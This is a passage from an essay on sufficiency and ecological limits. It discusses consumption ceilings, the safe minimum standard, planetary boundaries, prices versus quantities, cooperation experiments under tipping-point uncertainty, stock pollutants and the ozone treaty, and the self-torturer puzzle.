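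Princen's book *The Logic of Sufficiency* (2005) describes the lobster fishers of Monhegan, an island off the coast of Maine, who close their waters for part of each year. They could catch more in the short run, but they also want lobsters and a fishing community to remain in the future. Their limit applies to how they fish as a group, regardless of what each of them earns or eats.

### Does the floor already do the work?

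Green (2023), in *Ecological Limits*, reports a dispute about whether ceilings are needed in addition to a floor, the minimum of basic freedoms everyone should have. The philosopher Breena Holland proposed "capability ceilings", upper limits on what people are able to do, because some freedoms damage the environment on which other people's basic freedoms depend. Her example was driving large, fuel-hungry cars. Peeters, Dirix and Sterckx replied that such a ceiling is redundant, because nobody needs a car like that to reach the floor. If driving it pushes others below the floor, the floor already gives a reason to stop it.

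Green answers that a floor does not determine who should give something up first. Suppose two households take 20 buckets each and the other 18 take four each. Together they use 112 buckets, 12 too many, and every household is above the floor. They could all cut back a little, or the two large users could go down to 14 each. A ceiling of five buckets determines who should cut back first, because only the two large users are above it.

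The ceiling is therefore useful but less fundamental than it first appears, because it is a rule for sharing a reduction that the villagers have to make anyway.

### Who draws the line

One objection is that any line is arbitrary. Fuchs and colleagues collect living-space standards that seem to confirm this. One international code sets a minimum of 13.9 square metres for the first occupant of a home, while a Swiss decree sets a minimum of 40 for someone living alone. Researchers have proposed maximums of 20, 30 and 35 square metres per person. A Swiss pensioner living alone in the smallest flat the decree allows would exceed all three. If she shared with a friend, the decree would require 50 square metres, or 25 each.

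However, people live with many limits that could have been slightly different. Fuchs and colleagues mention alcohol limits for drivers, Singapore's limit on vehicle licences and a Swiss law that caps second homes at 20% of residences. Drivers don't become dangerous at one exact level of alcohol, but an exact limit is easier to enforce than a vague rule against driving drunk. A limit can be arbitrary within a range and still be much better than none. The objection is stronger if the range runs from 20 to 35 square metres and the law would force people to move house.

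In Undark's *Who Gets to Decide How Much Is ‘Enough’* (2026), the anthropologist Peter Sutoris argues that ceilings depend on political judgements about necessity and fairness, which experts should not make alone. He points to the bans on, and warnings against, "non-essential" travel during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials' categories often failed to fit couples of different nationalities, or people who had to travel to care for relatives.

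Sutoris prefers citizens' assemblies. Gough describes a French one in which 150 randomly selected people met over nine months and agreed on 149 proposals for cutting emissions. He also reports a London pilot in which citizens discussed what counts as luxury. Their examples included a second property, five or more holidays a year and private health insurance. People in a country without a public health service might not consider private health insurance a luxury.

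Gough holds that people meet the same basic needs, such as health, with different goods in different places. Private insurance may meet a basic need in one country and be a luxury in another.

Needs also differ among people in the same country. If a household at the spring includes someone whose illness requires six buckets a day, a uniform ceiling of five would leave that household with less than it needs. A fair ceiling therefore has to make exceptions for greater needs. These exceptions make the ceiling harder to enforce, because households that want more water for luxuries have a reason to falsely claim an illness.

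### When the floor is above the ceiling

At the spring, the floor is well below the equal share. But if the village grew to 34 households, they would need 102 buckets to reach the floor, and no corridor would remain.

Similarly, an acceptable minimum standard of living in a rich country can produce more greenhouse gas than climate targets allow. Since 2008, British researchers have asked groups of citizens what a household needs for such a standard. Gough cites a 2010 calculation that if everyone in Britain lived on a budget covering only those needs, emissions would fall by only 37%, to 7.3 tonnes per person. A more recent study he uses puts the level compatible with 1.5°C of warming at 2.5 tonnes by 2030 and 0.7 by 2050. Emissions on the minimum budget would be about three times the 2030 level and ten times the 2050 level.

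People need cars where towns have spread out and buses are rare, so Gough does not conclude that the citizens asked for luxuries. What counts as a necessity depends partly on what earlier governments built. Meeting the floor could take far less energy in a differently organised society. According to research he cites, everyone in a world of ten billion could have decent housing, health care, education and transport on 13 to 18.4 gigajoules of energy per person per year. Present use ranges from under 5 gigajoules in some countries to over 200 in others. The calculation assumes advanced technology and much lower demand among richer people, so it describes what might eventually be possible rather than what a government could require next year.

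### Incentives, prices and efficiency

Gough describes a way to calculate an income limit from the cost of ending poverty. One estimate for Britain put the limit at about £150,000 a year. Taxing away all income above that would raise enough to bring everyone up to the minimum income standard. However, such a limit may remove people's reason to earn more.

An income limit of £150,000 would raise £50,000 from a surgeon who earns £200,000, if she kept working the same hours. If she cut her hours and earned £150,000 instead, the limit would raise nothing from her, and some patients would wait longer for operations. Gough concedes that his examples do not answer such concerns.

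The objection does most damage to the argument from unmet needs, because that argument depends on raising money, and a lower tax rate might raise more. It does less damage to the argument from political equality, because people can't buy influence with money they never earn. A stronger challenge to that argument is that strict limits on political donations might achieve the same result at a lower cost. But those limits might not be enough, since wealthy people can also buy newspapers or threaten to move factories abroad.

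Economists may also ask why a personal ceiling is necessary when a price could limit use. Suppose the villagers give each household three free buckets and auction the other 40. Nobody falls below the floor and the total stays at 100, but one rich household could buy all 40. If the villagers instead give each household five buckets and let people trade, a household that wants 43 would have to pay the other nineteen for two buckets each.

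Bärnthaler objects that markets leave unsustainable options available, whereas a ceiling removes them. This is a good objection to a simple tax, because nobody can be sure how many buckets people will still buy at a given price, but a poor one to selling shares of a fixed total, because the 101st bucket is not for sale. The effect on the spring is the same whoever uses the water, so a personal ceiling needs a further reason, such as the unfairness of letting wealth decide who gets it.

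Bärnthaler combines the two approaches. His housing proposal would guarantee everyone a minimum amount of floor space. Above that, people would pay market prices and a progressive tax on each additional square metre, up to a maximum. Sutoris mentions two similar policies for air travel: levies that rise with each flight a person takes in a year, and personal flight budgets.

Efficiency can also change how much is enough. If the households learn to reuse washing water and need only two buckets each, the floor takes 40 buckets in total instead of 60. The equal share is still five buckets, but people can do more with them. A second spring would increase that share.

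Lehtonen and Heikkurinen (2022), in *Sufficiency and Sustainability*, warn that efficiency may reduce the damage from each unit without reducing the total, because of the *rebound effect*. People who save water on washing, for example, may use it on their gardens. They also report ecological economists' criticism that restraint can be offset in the same way. If ten households each voluntarily cut their use from five buckets of water to four, other households may take the ten buckets saved.

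A limit on the total prevents both problems if people enforce it. It also makes efficiency more valuable, because whatever is saved can be used for something else. The dispute is over whether efficiency can make the limit unnecessary. Gough and Bärnthaler think cleaner technology will not cut emissions fast enough by itself. If they are wrong, their ecological case for limiting consumption is much weaker.

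### From consumption to technology

The limits so far apply to how much people use, but limits can also apply to how powerful a technology becomes, even if each person uses very little of it. The social critic Ivan Illich argued for such limits in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). By "tools" he meant institutions such as schools and hospitals as well as machines. He thought a tool could serve people well up to a point and then, as it grew, begin to defeat its own purpose.

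His best-known example, from *Energy and Equity* (1974), is the car. He calculated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car or earning the money to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. That is less than five miles an hour, not much faster than walking. Meanwhile shops and workplaces moved further apart, so people without cars could no longer manage on foot. Illich therefore wanted to limit speed to about that of a bicycle.

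The calculation proves less than it seems to. Someone who earns twice as much per hour needs less time to pay for the car, so the car's real speed rises with wages. The calculation also treats all trips alike, although a fast trip to hospital may be worth many slow ones to the office. Illich's point about people without cars is stronger. The more powerful tool changed the town, so refusing to buy a car no longer preserved the old way of life.

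*Enough* (2003), by the American writer Bill McKibben, is mainly about genetically engineering embryos to improve future children. McKibben thought that human beings were already good enough. He feared that parents would feel forced to buy improvements because other parents were buying them, and that each new version would make earlier children seem out of date. He also thought that a child engineered to run fast could never be sure that her victories were her own.

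Critics can reply that parents already shape their children's abilities in many ways, and that vaccines also improve on nature. The fear of a race between parents is more persuasive. A parent might prefer that nobody engineer children but still engineer their own once others have started, which is a reason to set a common limit rather than rely on personal restraint.

The argument changes when we move from consumption to technology. At the spring, what one household gives up is available to another, but a recipe for a medicine can serve any number of households without running out, so there may be no equal share to calculate. Gough's test then becomes whether everyone could have the technology safely. Even if anyone could afford a machine for making new viruses, it could not be extended to everyone without disaster.

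A ceiling on technology may also harm people who have too little, rather than those who have more than enough. Gough argues that basic needs are satiable, meaning that after a certain point more food or living space contributes almost nothing to them. Taking a household's 43rd bucket therefore does little to its needs. But people with an incurable disease need a better medicine than anyone has yet made. If a limit on biotechnology meant to protect people prevents that medicine, it keeps these patients below the floor.

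Enforcement changes too. A household that secretly takes a sixth bucket does little damage. If a technology is dangerous above a certain power, one company that exceeds the limit may be enough to cause the harm, even if the others comply. Officials have fewer people to watch but less room for error. They also need a way to measure the technology's power, which is harder than counting buckets. For AI, one proposed measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

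### Would the limit remain if the harm were gone?

A ceiling is *instrumental* if it is meant to bring about or protect something else, and *intrinsic* if staying below it is valuable in itself. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the limit should remain if the harm disappeared.

Robeyns distinguishes intrinsic from instrumental limits on wealth and defends only an instrumental one. Her reasons for it would no longer apply if nobody were poor, money could not buy political power, and the climate were safe. The ecological ceiling on consumption is also instrumental. If clean water were unlimited, for example, filling a swimming pool would be acceptable.

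Illich is harder to classify. He thought very high energy use would damage society even if the energy were clean, but he wanted the limit in order to protect people's independence and equality, so it is still instrumental. McKibben comes closest to defending an intrinsic ceiling. Part of his case would still apply if genetic engineering were perfectly safe and free to everyone, because he thinks people would lose something by no longer accepting the abilities they were born with.

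An intrinsic ceiling has the advantage that the case for it doesn't depend on whether the technology is safe. But it relies on a view of the good life that many reasonable people reject, and it is hard to see why a state should impose that view on parents who want to spare their child a weak heart. An instrumental ceiling requires much less agreement, because a believer in human enhancement and a follower of McKibben can both support a limit that prevents an epidemic.

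But that agreement depends on facts. The villagers can set their ceiling at five buckets because they know the spring refills at 100 buckets a day. If estimates ranged from 50 to 150, the equal share could be anything from 2.5 buckets, which is below the floor, to 7.5.

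## Setting a ceiling without knowing where the danger lies

If the villagers don't know how fast their spring refills, they could try five buckets each and watch the water level. If they took too much, they would run short for a few days and learn to take less. But suppose the village is by the sea, and overuse would let salt water into the spring permanently. The spring then has a *tipping point*, a level beyond which a natural system changes sharply or cannot return. The villagers could find it only by ruining their water, so they must choose a ceiling without knowing how close it is to the tipping point.

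### The safe minimum standard

The economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a rule for such cases in his book *Resource Conservation* (1952). Seidl and Tisdell (2000) reconstruct his argument in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*. It concerns resources that renew themselves, such as wild species and groundwater. If people reduce such a resource too far, they can no longer restore it at a reasonable cost. Ciriacy-Wantrup called the uncertain range around that point the critical zone, and his *safe minimum standard* keeps the resource above the whole zone. Requiring this minimum to remain in nature puts a ceiling on what people can take.

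Like Sunstein, Ciriacy-Wantrup judged irreversibility by the cost of reversal, so he thought the point of no return depended on technology, wants and institutions as well as biology. If someone invented a cheap way to flush salt water out of a spring, the villagers could risk drawing more water, even though the geology would be the same.

He also thought it impractical to define most standards as a single quantity, and preferred to regulate what people do. The lobster fishers of Monhegan do this by closing their waters for part of the year, which doesn't require knowing how many lobsters the population can lose. Seidl and Tisdell cite research which found that communities managing a shared resource usually limit how, when and where people harvest rather than how much.

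Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted society to meet the standard "under all conditions". He expected this to cost little compared with losing the resource, and he left economists to find the cheapest way to do it. In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, Bishop (1978) gave the version most people now know, which is to avoid extinction "unless the social costs are unacceptably large".

When *The Economics of Endangered Species* (Bishop, 1977) discussed the California condor, only about 50 were left. Their last major nesting area looked promising for oil and gas, but exploration there would almost certainly have killed them off. Nobody could say what the condor might be worth to later generations. People had already misjudged the value of horseshoe crabs, which some American states paid bounties for killing before medical researchers found them useful for detecting bacterial toxins.

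The original standard would keep the oil in the ground, while Bishop's version would allow extraction if giving up the oil cost too much. He treats how much is too much as a question of distribution between generations, since people alive now would lose the oil if it stayed in the ground and people born later would lose the bird if it were extracted. Seidl and Tisdell argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot settle this question. Bishop's exception leaves the hardest part of the decision to whoever applies it, although having an exception seems reasonable, since few people would let a hospital close to save a beetle.

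Economists had hoped that game theory would justify the safe minimum standard, because the standard seemed to follow from the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, found that two equally plausible games give opposite answers. In an invented example, saving a rare plant costs 5 and an epidemic costs 100. If doctors know the plant contains a cure but not whether the disease will come, saving it costs 5 at worst and losing it costs 100 at worst, so the rule saves the plant. If the disease has already come but nobody knows whether the plant contains a cure, saving it costs 105 at worst and losing it costs 100, so the rule lets it die out.

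The second answer has the same fault as maximin in the case of the dying lake, because it gives up a chance of avoiding disaster to save a small sum. Minimax regret would save the plant in both games.

### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 the climate scientist Johan Rockström and his colleagues applied a similar idea to the whole Earth. They identified nine natural systems, such as the climate and the ozone layer, and proposed a *planetary boundary* for each, set at the cautious end of an estimated zone of uncertainty. Green stresses that people choose these boundaries, whereas tipping points are features of nature.

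The boundary for atmospheric carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, and the zone above it now extends to 450. In 2009 the zone extended to 550. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) report in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that the earlier range came from evidence about when the polar ice sheets had tipped in the past. Lowering the top of the zone did not change the boundary, which is set at the bottom. The concentration had passed 410 by 2020, and Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* put it at 423, more than two-thirds of the way through the zone.

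The Planetary Health Check (2026), an annual assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reports that seven of the nine boundaries have been crossed. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* lists four in the high-risk zone: climate change, loss of living nature, disrupted nutrient cycles, and synthetic substances such as plastics. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. Airborne particles and the ozone layer are still within their boundaries, but particles exceed safe levels in regions such as South Asia, and the ozone layer's recovery has slowed.

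NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* explains that crossing a planetary boundary raises the risk of large and possibly irreversible change but does not necessarily bring immediate catastrophe.

The boundaries are only partly "scientifically defined guardrails", as the Planetary Health Check calls them. Scientists can estimate where the zone begins and ends, but the same evidence is compatible with a ceiling of 350 for people who will accept hardly any risk and 400 for people who will accept more. Green points out that the choice depends on how much risk to human development is acceptable, and that values also affect the estimate of the zone itself. Someone has to decide how sure to be that the tipping point lies inside it. A zone with a 99% chance of containing the tipping point is wider than one with a 90% chance, so its cautious end is lower.

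### What the cautious end costs

Suppose a tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere in a zone 100 units wide. Each unit of use is worth 5, and crossing the tipping point causes a loss of *L*. If people go *x* units into the zone, they gain 5*x* and run an *x*% chance of the loss, so on average they get

5*x* − (*x*/100) × *L* = *x* × (5 − *L*/100).

If *L* is greater than 500, each unit makes them worse off on average, so they should stop at the bottom of the zone. If *L* is less than 500, each unit makes them better off on average, so they should go to the top, even though they are then certain to cross the tipping point. Maximin gives the same answer, because the worst result is 0 if they stop at the bottom and 500 − *L* if they go to the top.

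Both assumptions are open to doubt. The first units are often worth more than the last, just as the buckets of water a household drinks are worth more to it than the ones it pours into a pool. And people may think the tipping point is more likely to be near the middle of the zone than at its edges. The table shows how many units into the zone people should go under each assumption for the best average result.

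| | Loss of 400 | Loss of 600 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit worth 5, tipping point equally likely anywhere | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Units worth 10 at first, falling steadily to 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Every unit worth 5, likelihood rising steadily to the middle and then falling | 100 | 21 | 13 |

With a loss of 600, the best ceiling can be 0, 21 or 40, depending on assumptions that the evidence may not settle. If the loss is very large, all three ceilings are at or near zero, so a very low ceiling is easiest to defend for a harm such as the collapse of an ice sheet. It is harder to defend when each unit of use is very valuable. If each unit were worth 20 because it kept somebody above the floor of basic needs, the loss in the first row would have to exceed 2,000 to justify such a low ceiling.

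People who agree on all the science can also disagree about *L*. Someone who gives less weight to people born in 2200 will put a lower value on the ice sheet and accept a higher ceiling. Treating 350 as a purely scientific result hides that disagreement.

### Boundaries without a tipping point

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a tipping point somewhere in the zone. In 2018 the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm rejected that assumption for biodiversity. They argued that there was no good evidence of a global level of species loss at which ecosystems suddenly fail, and that losing species does harm long before any such level. They also thought a boundary could be bad for policy, because governments might treat the destruction of nature as safe until they reached it.

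Rockström and several colleagues replied that they had never claimed every boundary marks a global tipping point. Some boundaries concern gradual changes that make natural systems less able to recover from shocks, and these changes can cause regional tipping points or add to the pressure on other systems. On their account, a boundary marks where the risk begins to rise to worrying levels, and further damage within it is not harmless.

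The reply answers the charge that the boundaries rest on imaginary tipping points, but it also weakens the case for any particular number. If each unit of use does harm worth 3 and brings benefits worth 5, the balance is the same at the fortieth unit as at the sixtieth, and there is no obvious reason to stop at the bottom of a zone of uncertainty. People might still agree on a limit because it is easy to enforce, as they do with alcohol limits for drivers. Montoya and his colleagues are also right that the word "safe" encourages people to use everything up to the limit.

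### A limit or a price

Whether harm is gradual or sudden also affects what kind of rule to use. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared a limit on the amount of pollution with a tax on each unit. A regulator who knew exactly what it cost companies to cut pollution could get the same result either way. Without that knowledge, she can fix the amount of pollution with a limit or the cost of the last unit cut with a tax, but the other remains uncertain.

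Suppose factories around a lake release 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. In one case, cutting the first tonne costs €1,000, the second €2,000 and so on. In the other, each of these costs is €40,000 higher. The two cases are equally likely, and only the factories know which is true.

If each tonne does €60,000 of damage, a tax of €60,000 per tonne gives the best result. The factories cut 60 tonnes if cutting is cheap and 20 if it is expensive, stopping when the next tonne would cost more to cut than it does in damage. A rule that they always cut 40 tonnes, the average of the two, wastes about €200,000 in either case.

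Suppose instead that the pollutant is harmless up to 60 tonnes and anything more kills the lake. A rule requiring the factories to cut 40 tonnes always saves it. Under a tax of €60,000, they cut only 20 tonnes if cutting is expensive, and the lake dies. A tax of €80,000 would save the lake for certain, but if cutting were cheap, the factories would cut 80 tonnes and waste about €2.4 million on the last 40.

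Weitzman found that, for small uncertainties, a limit is better than a tax when the harm from an extra unit of pollution rises more steeply as pollution grows than the cost of avoiding a unit rises as cuts deepen. When the harm rises less steeply than the cost, a tax is better. A known tipping point is the extreme case for a limit.

This argument for a limit can fail when the tipping point is uncertain. If losing the lake would cost €6 million and the tipping point were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 tonnes, each tonne would add a 1% chance of losing it, or €60,000 on average. That is the same cost per tonne as in the first case, where the tax was perfect. The choice again depends on *L*, because a limit at the cautious end of the zone is still better when the loss is so large that people should stay out of the zone whatever it costs them.

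A regulator can also combine the two, by setting a limit and selling permits to exceed it at a high fixed price. Bishop's clause about unacceptable costs has much the same effect, except that nobody states the price in advance.

### Will people keep to it?

A ceiling also has to hold when each party is tempted to leave the effort to others. Barrett's theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* is that countries can cooperate to avoid a known catastrophe because each one's effort is worth making if the others do their part. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in the laboratory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Most groups avoided the tipping point when the players knew where it was, even if they didn't know how bad crossing it would be, but cooperation collapsed when its location was uncertain.

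In a 2014 paper, they looked for the amount of uncertainty at which this happens. The paper covered 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five treatments. Two of the treatments came from the earlier experiment. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the tipping point, every player lost €15.

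The players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. After they contributed, a computerised spinning wheel picked the tipping point from a range they had been told in advance. More chips meant more safety, so the cautious target was the top of the range.

Inside the range, an expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 she gets back. If the range is *W* chips wide, the chip lowers the risk by 1/*W*, which is worth €15/*W* to her, so buying it is in her interest only if *W* is 15.8 or less. For the group, the chip costs €0.50 after everyone's returns and lowers the risk to the ten players' combined €150, so it is worth buying in ranges up to 300 chips wide. In all five treatments the group did best by reaching the top of the range, but in the three with the widest ranges, each player did better by holding back.

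| Tipping point (chips) | Needed for certain safety | Average contributed | Players who kept their pledges | Result for the ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 151 | 98% | Eight avoided catastrophe |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 154 | 80% | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had a 30% to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117 | 55% | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 113 | 46% | None avoided it |
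| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77 | 18% | Nine were certain to suffer it, and one had a 7% chance of escape |

The results changed between ranges 10 and 20 chips wide, as the theory predicted. Players knew what total would be safe. In the range from 140 to 160, 64% of them pledged 16 chips, enough to make the group safe if everyone did it, but only 33% contributed that many. Even in the widest range, players would have finished with €10 each from the game if they had all given everything, whereas players in a group that gave nothing lost €4 each. (A separate €20 payment ensured that nobody lost money overall.) Governments can use a planetary boundary at the cautious end as a safe total, but it gives each of them no more reason to contribute its share than these players had.

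In real negotiations, countries meet repeatedly and scientists may learn more between meetings. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of what they had left if their group's total contributions fell below a tipping point. Some groups knew the tipping point was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and two-thirds of those groups unexpectedly received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

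| What the groups knew | Average contributed | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping point of $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning raised contributions, but with only ten groups per treatment, the rise from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups that received the warning reached $132, the total needed to make a group safe, or $22 per member.

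Under full uncertainty, the groups contributed $101, close to the best group total of about $107 in Hurlstone and colleagues' own model. That total was well inside the range. Certain safety would have cost the groups all $240 they had, leaving nothing to protect. Hurlstone and colleagues interpret the lower contributions as a failure of cooperation, but their model supports a more favorable interpretation. In the Magdeburg game, by contrast, the groups could afford the cautious end and it was worth paying for, but they still did not reach it.

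Both experiments used small sums, players with equal means, and a tipping point that certainly existed, so they are better evidence about incentives than about what governments will do. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a tipping point is very uncertain, fear of crossing it is too weak to hold an agreement together, and countries need some other penalty for breaking the agreement. Their example is the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. A country that refused to join lost access to trade in CFCs with the members, regardless of what anyone knew about the limits of the ozone layer.

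## Harms that build up slowly

Trade restrictions could persuade countries to stop making CFCs, but they could not remove the gas already in the air. Damage to the ozone layer is a stock harm, so it continues for as long as too much of the accumulated gas remains. Noise from a factory machine, by contrast, stops when the factory switches the machine off.

If *S* is the stock, *E* the amount people add each year and *δ* the fraction that decays each year, then

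yearly change in *S* = *E* − *δS*.

If the stock starts at zero and the inflow stays constant, the stock after *t* years is

*S* = (*E*/*δ*) × (1 − exp(−*δt*)).

A gas with an inflow of 1 unit a year and a decay rate of 1% a year would eventually level off at a stock of 100 units, where decay matches the inflow. If the gas is harmless up to 60 units, it does no damage for about 92 years. If people need another 20 years to notice the damage, the stock reaches about 67 units by then. Even if they stop all emissions at once, it takes about 11 years to fall back to 60.

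Smaller cuts do much less than one might expect.

| Cut in emissions once people notice | Level the stock moves towards | Years until it is back at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 11 |
| 50% | 50 | 55 |
| 40% | 60 | Never quite |
| 25% | 75 | Never, because it keeps rising |

A government that cut emissions by a quarter would have made a real sacrifice, and the damage would still get worse every year.

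Delay does more harm when emissions are growing. If they have grown by 3% a year for a long time, the stock grows at about the same rate, so in 20 years it rises from 60 to about 108. If emissions then stopped completely, the stock would take about 59 years to fall back to 60.

If a harmful substance doesn't decay, stopping its release only prevents further harm. Carbon dioxide comes close to this. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives figures from a United Nations report of October 2026. Five more years of emissions at the current rate would add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. To bring warming back to 1.5°C, people would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes from the air this century and store it permanently, and it is uncertain whether they can. The slight fall in total greenhouse gas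 emissions from 2024 to 2025 doesn't mean there was less carbon dioxide in the air.

### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about CFCs in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe to use in a kitchen but also means that almost nothing near the ground removes them. Molina and Rowland estimated that the gases might stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, a decay of roughly 0.7% to 2.5% a year, and that concentrations could reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time.

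Chlorofluorocarbons eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, releases it and reacts with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands. Molina and Rowland worked this out before anyone had observed a loss of ozone.

The scientists who predicted ozone loss were right about its cause, but they did not foresee the hole over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985. The freed chlorine and bromine interact with particles in clouds that form in the very cold air of the Antarctic stratosphere (NOAA, 2026). A minister who waited for a complete account of the danger would not have acted before the hole appeared.

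Early action was possible largely because it was cheap. Spray cans used a large share of the CFCs, and manufacturers could switch to other propellants or a simple pump. If the warning had proved wrong, the harm would have been minor, such as people switching to roll-on deodorant needlessly. A small number of chemical companies made most of the gas, so governments did not have to police millions of people. Scientists could also test parts of the theory in the laboratory and with balloons, without waiting for the damage. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

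Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change, and they kept using CFCs. The episode is therefore good evidence that governments can act early on a harm that builds up slowly, but weaker evidence that they will when acting is expensive.

In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which recognised ozone depletion as a global problem (World Meteorological Organization [WMO], 2025). The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Halving emissions of a long-lived gas may not stop it from building up. In the example above, a stock of 40 would keep climbing towards 50 if emissions fell by half. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) credits continuous ozone monitoring with a key role in evaluating the treaty and in later changes to it.

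Rich countries also paid part of poor countries' costs, which made it less likely that the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances would push anyone below the floor. The treaty's fund received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, and the phase-out is 99.5% complete, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

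Even so, the ozone layer is recovering very slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of ozone-depleting gases over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since declined by about a third relative to their levels before the ozone hole. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (November 2026) gives the 2070s as researchers' estimate for the hole's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes researchers' warning that space debris and emissions from chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade. Both Antarctic estimates, 2066 and the 2070s, are around eighty years or more after the treaty was signed.

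Judging the treaty by a single year could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 ozone hole was one of the smallest in decades, while NOAA ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years. Unusual winds around the South Pole explain the size of the 2026 hole, which would have been even larger if ozone-depleting gases had been as plentiful as they were in 2000.

The substitutes created another stock harm. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too. KT Press reports that the emissions countries declare for one of these gases, HFC-23, differ from those scientists infer from measurements of the air. The gap is embarrassing, but it also shows that a limit is much easier to keep when someone can measure the stock without relying on the people who add to it.

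### The self-torturer

When the stock in the example reaches 60, one more year of emissions adds only 0.4. An official who asks each year whether another year of emissions would do much harm could honestly answer no every time.

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a clear case of this problem in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990). A man wears a device that runs an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may try all the settings and compare them. He then returns to his current setting and decides whether to move up by one. Each time he moves up, he gets $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

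He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers to move up one setting and take the money. After about 19 years he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give it all back to return to 0. His preferences are *intransitive*. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000.

The usual explanations for bad decisions don't apply to the self-torturer. He knows from the start how much the top setting hurts, so better science would not help. Nobody else's behaviour tempts him to leave the effort to others, as happened to the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. In *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005), the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applies the puzzle to pollution. She argues that when each act has a negligible effect, even a unified group with full information can ruin its environment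 just by following understandable preferences. If she is right, a world government would not by itself solve climate change.

Real polluters are in some ways worse placed than the self-torturer. He feels his own pain, whereas most of the effects of present emissions will fall on people in the future, as Davidson points out in *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations*. In other ways polluters are better placed, because many pollutants decay, while he can never turn down the dial.

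### Harm that nobody can feel

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a version of the same problem that involves many people. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a dial a thousand times, and no single turn makes the victim's pain noticeably worse, but by the end the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's dial once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

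In Derek Parfit's "Harmless Torturers" example, a thousand torturers stop torturing one victim each and instead each increase the pain of all thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. The victims suffer as much as before, and hardly anyone thinks the new method makes the torturers innocent. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone makes no noticeable difference. He also thought that someone's pain could become slightly worse without their noticing.

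The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) recounts an example from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who imagines driving a gas-guzzling car for fun and argues that global warming is not his fault. On the United Nations figures, a drive that emits 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide adds about a hundred-trillionth of a degree to global temperature, which is too little for anyone to feel.

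Kagan (2011) replies to Parfit that some step must make a difference, since a thousand steps of exactly no harm can't add up to agony. In a simple version of the argument, a butcher orders 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens die, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so each customer is responsible for one chicken's death on average.

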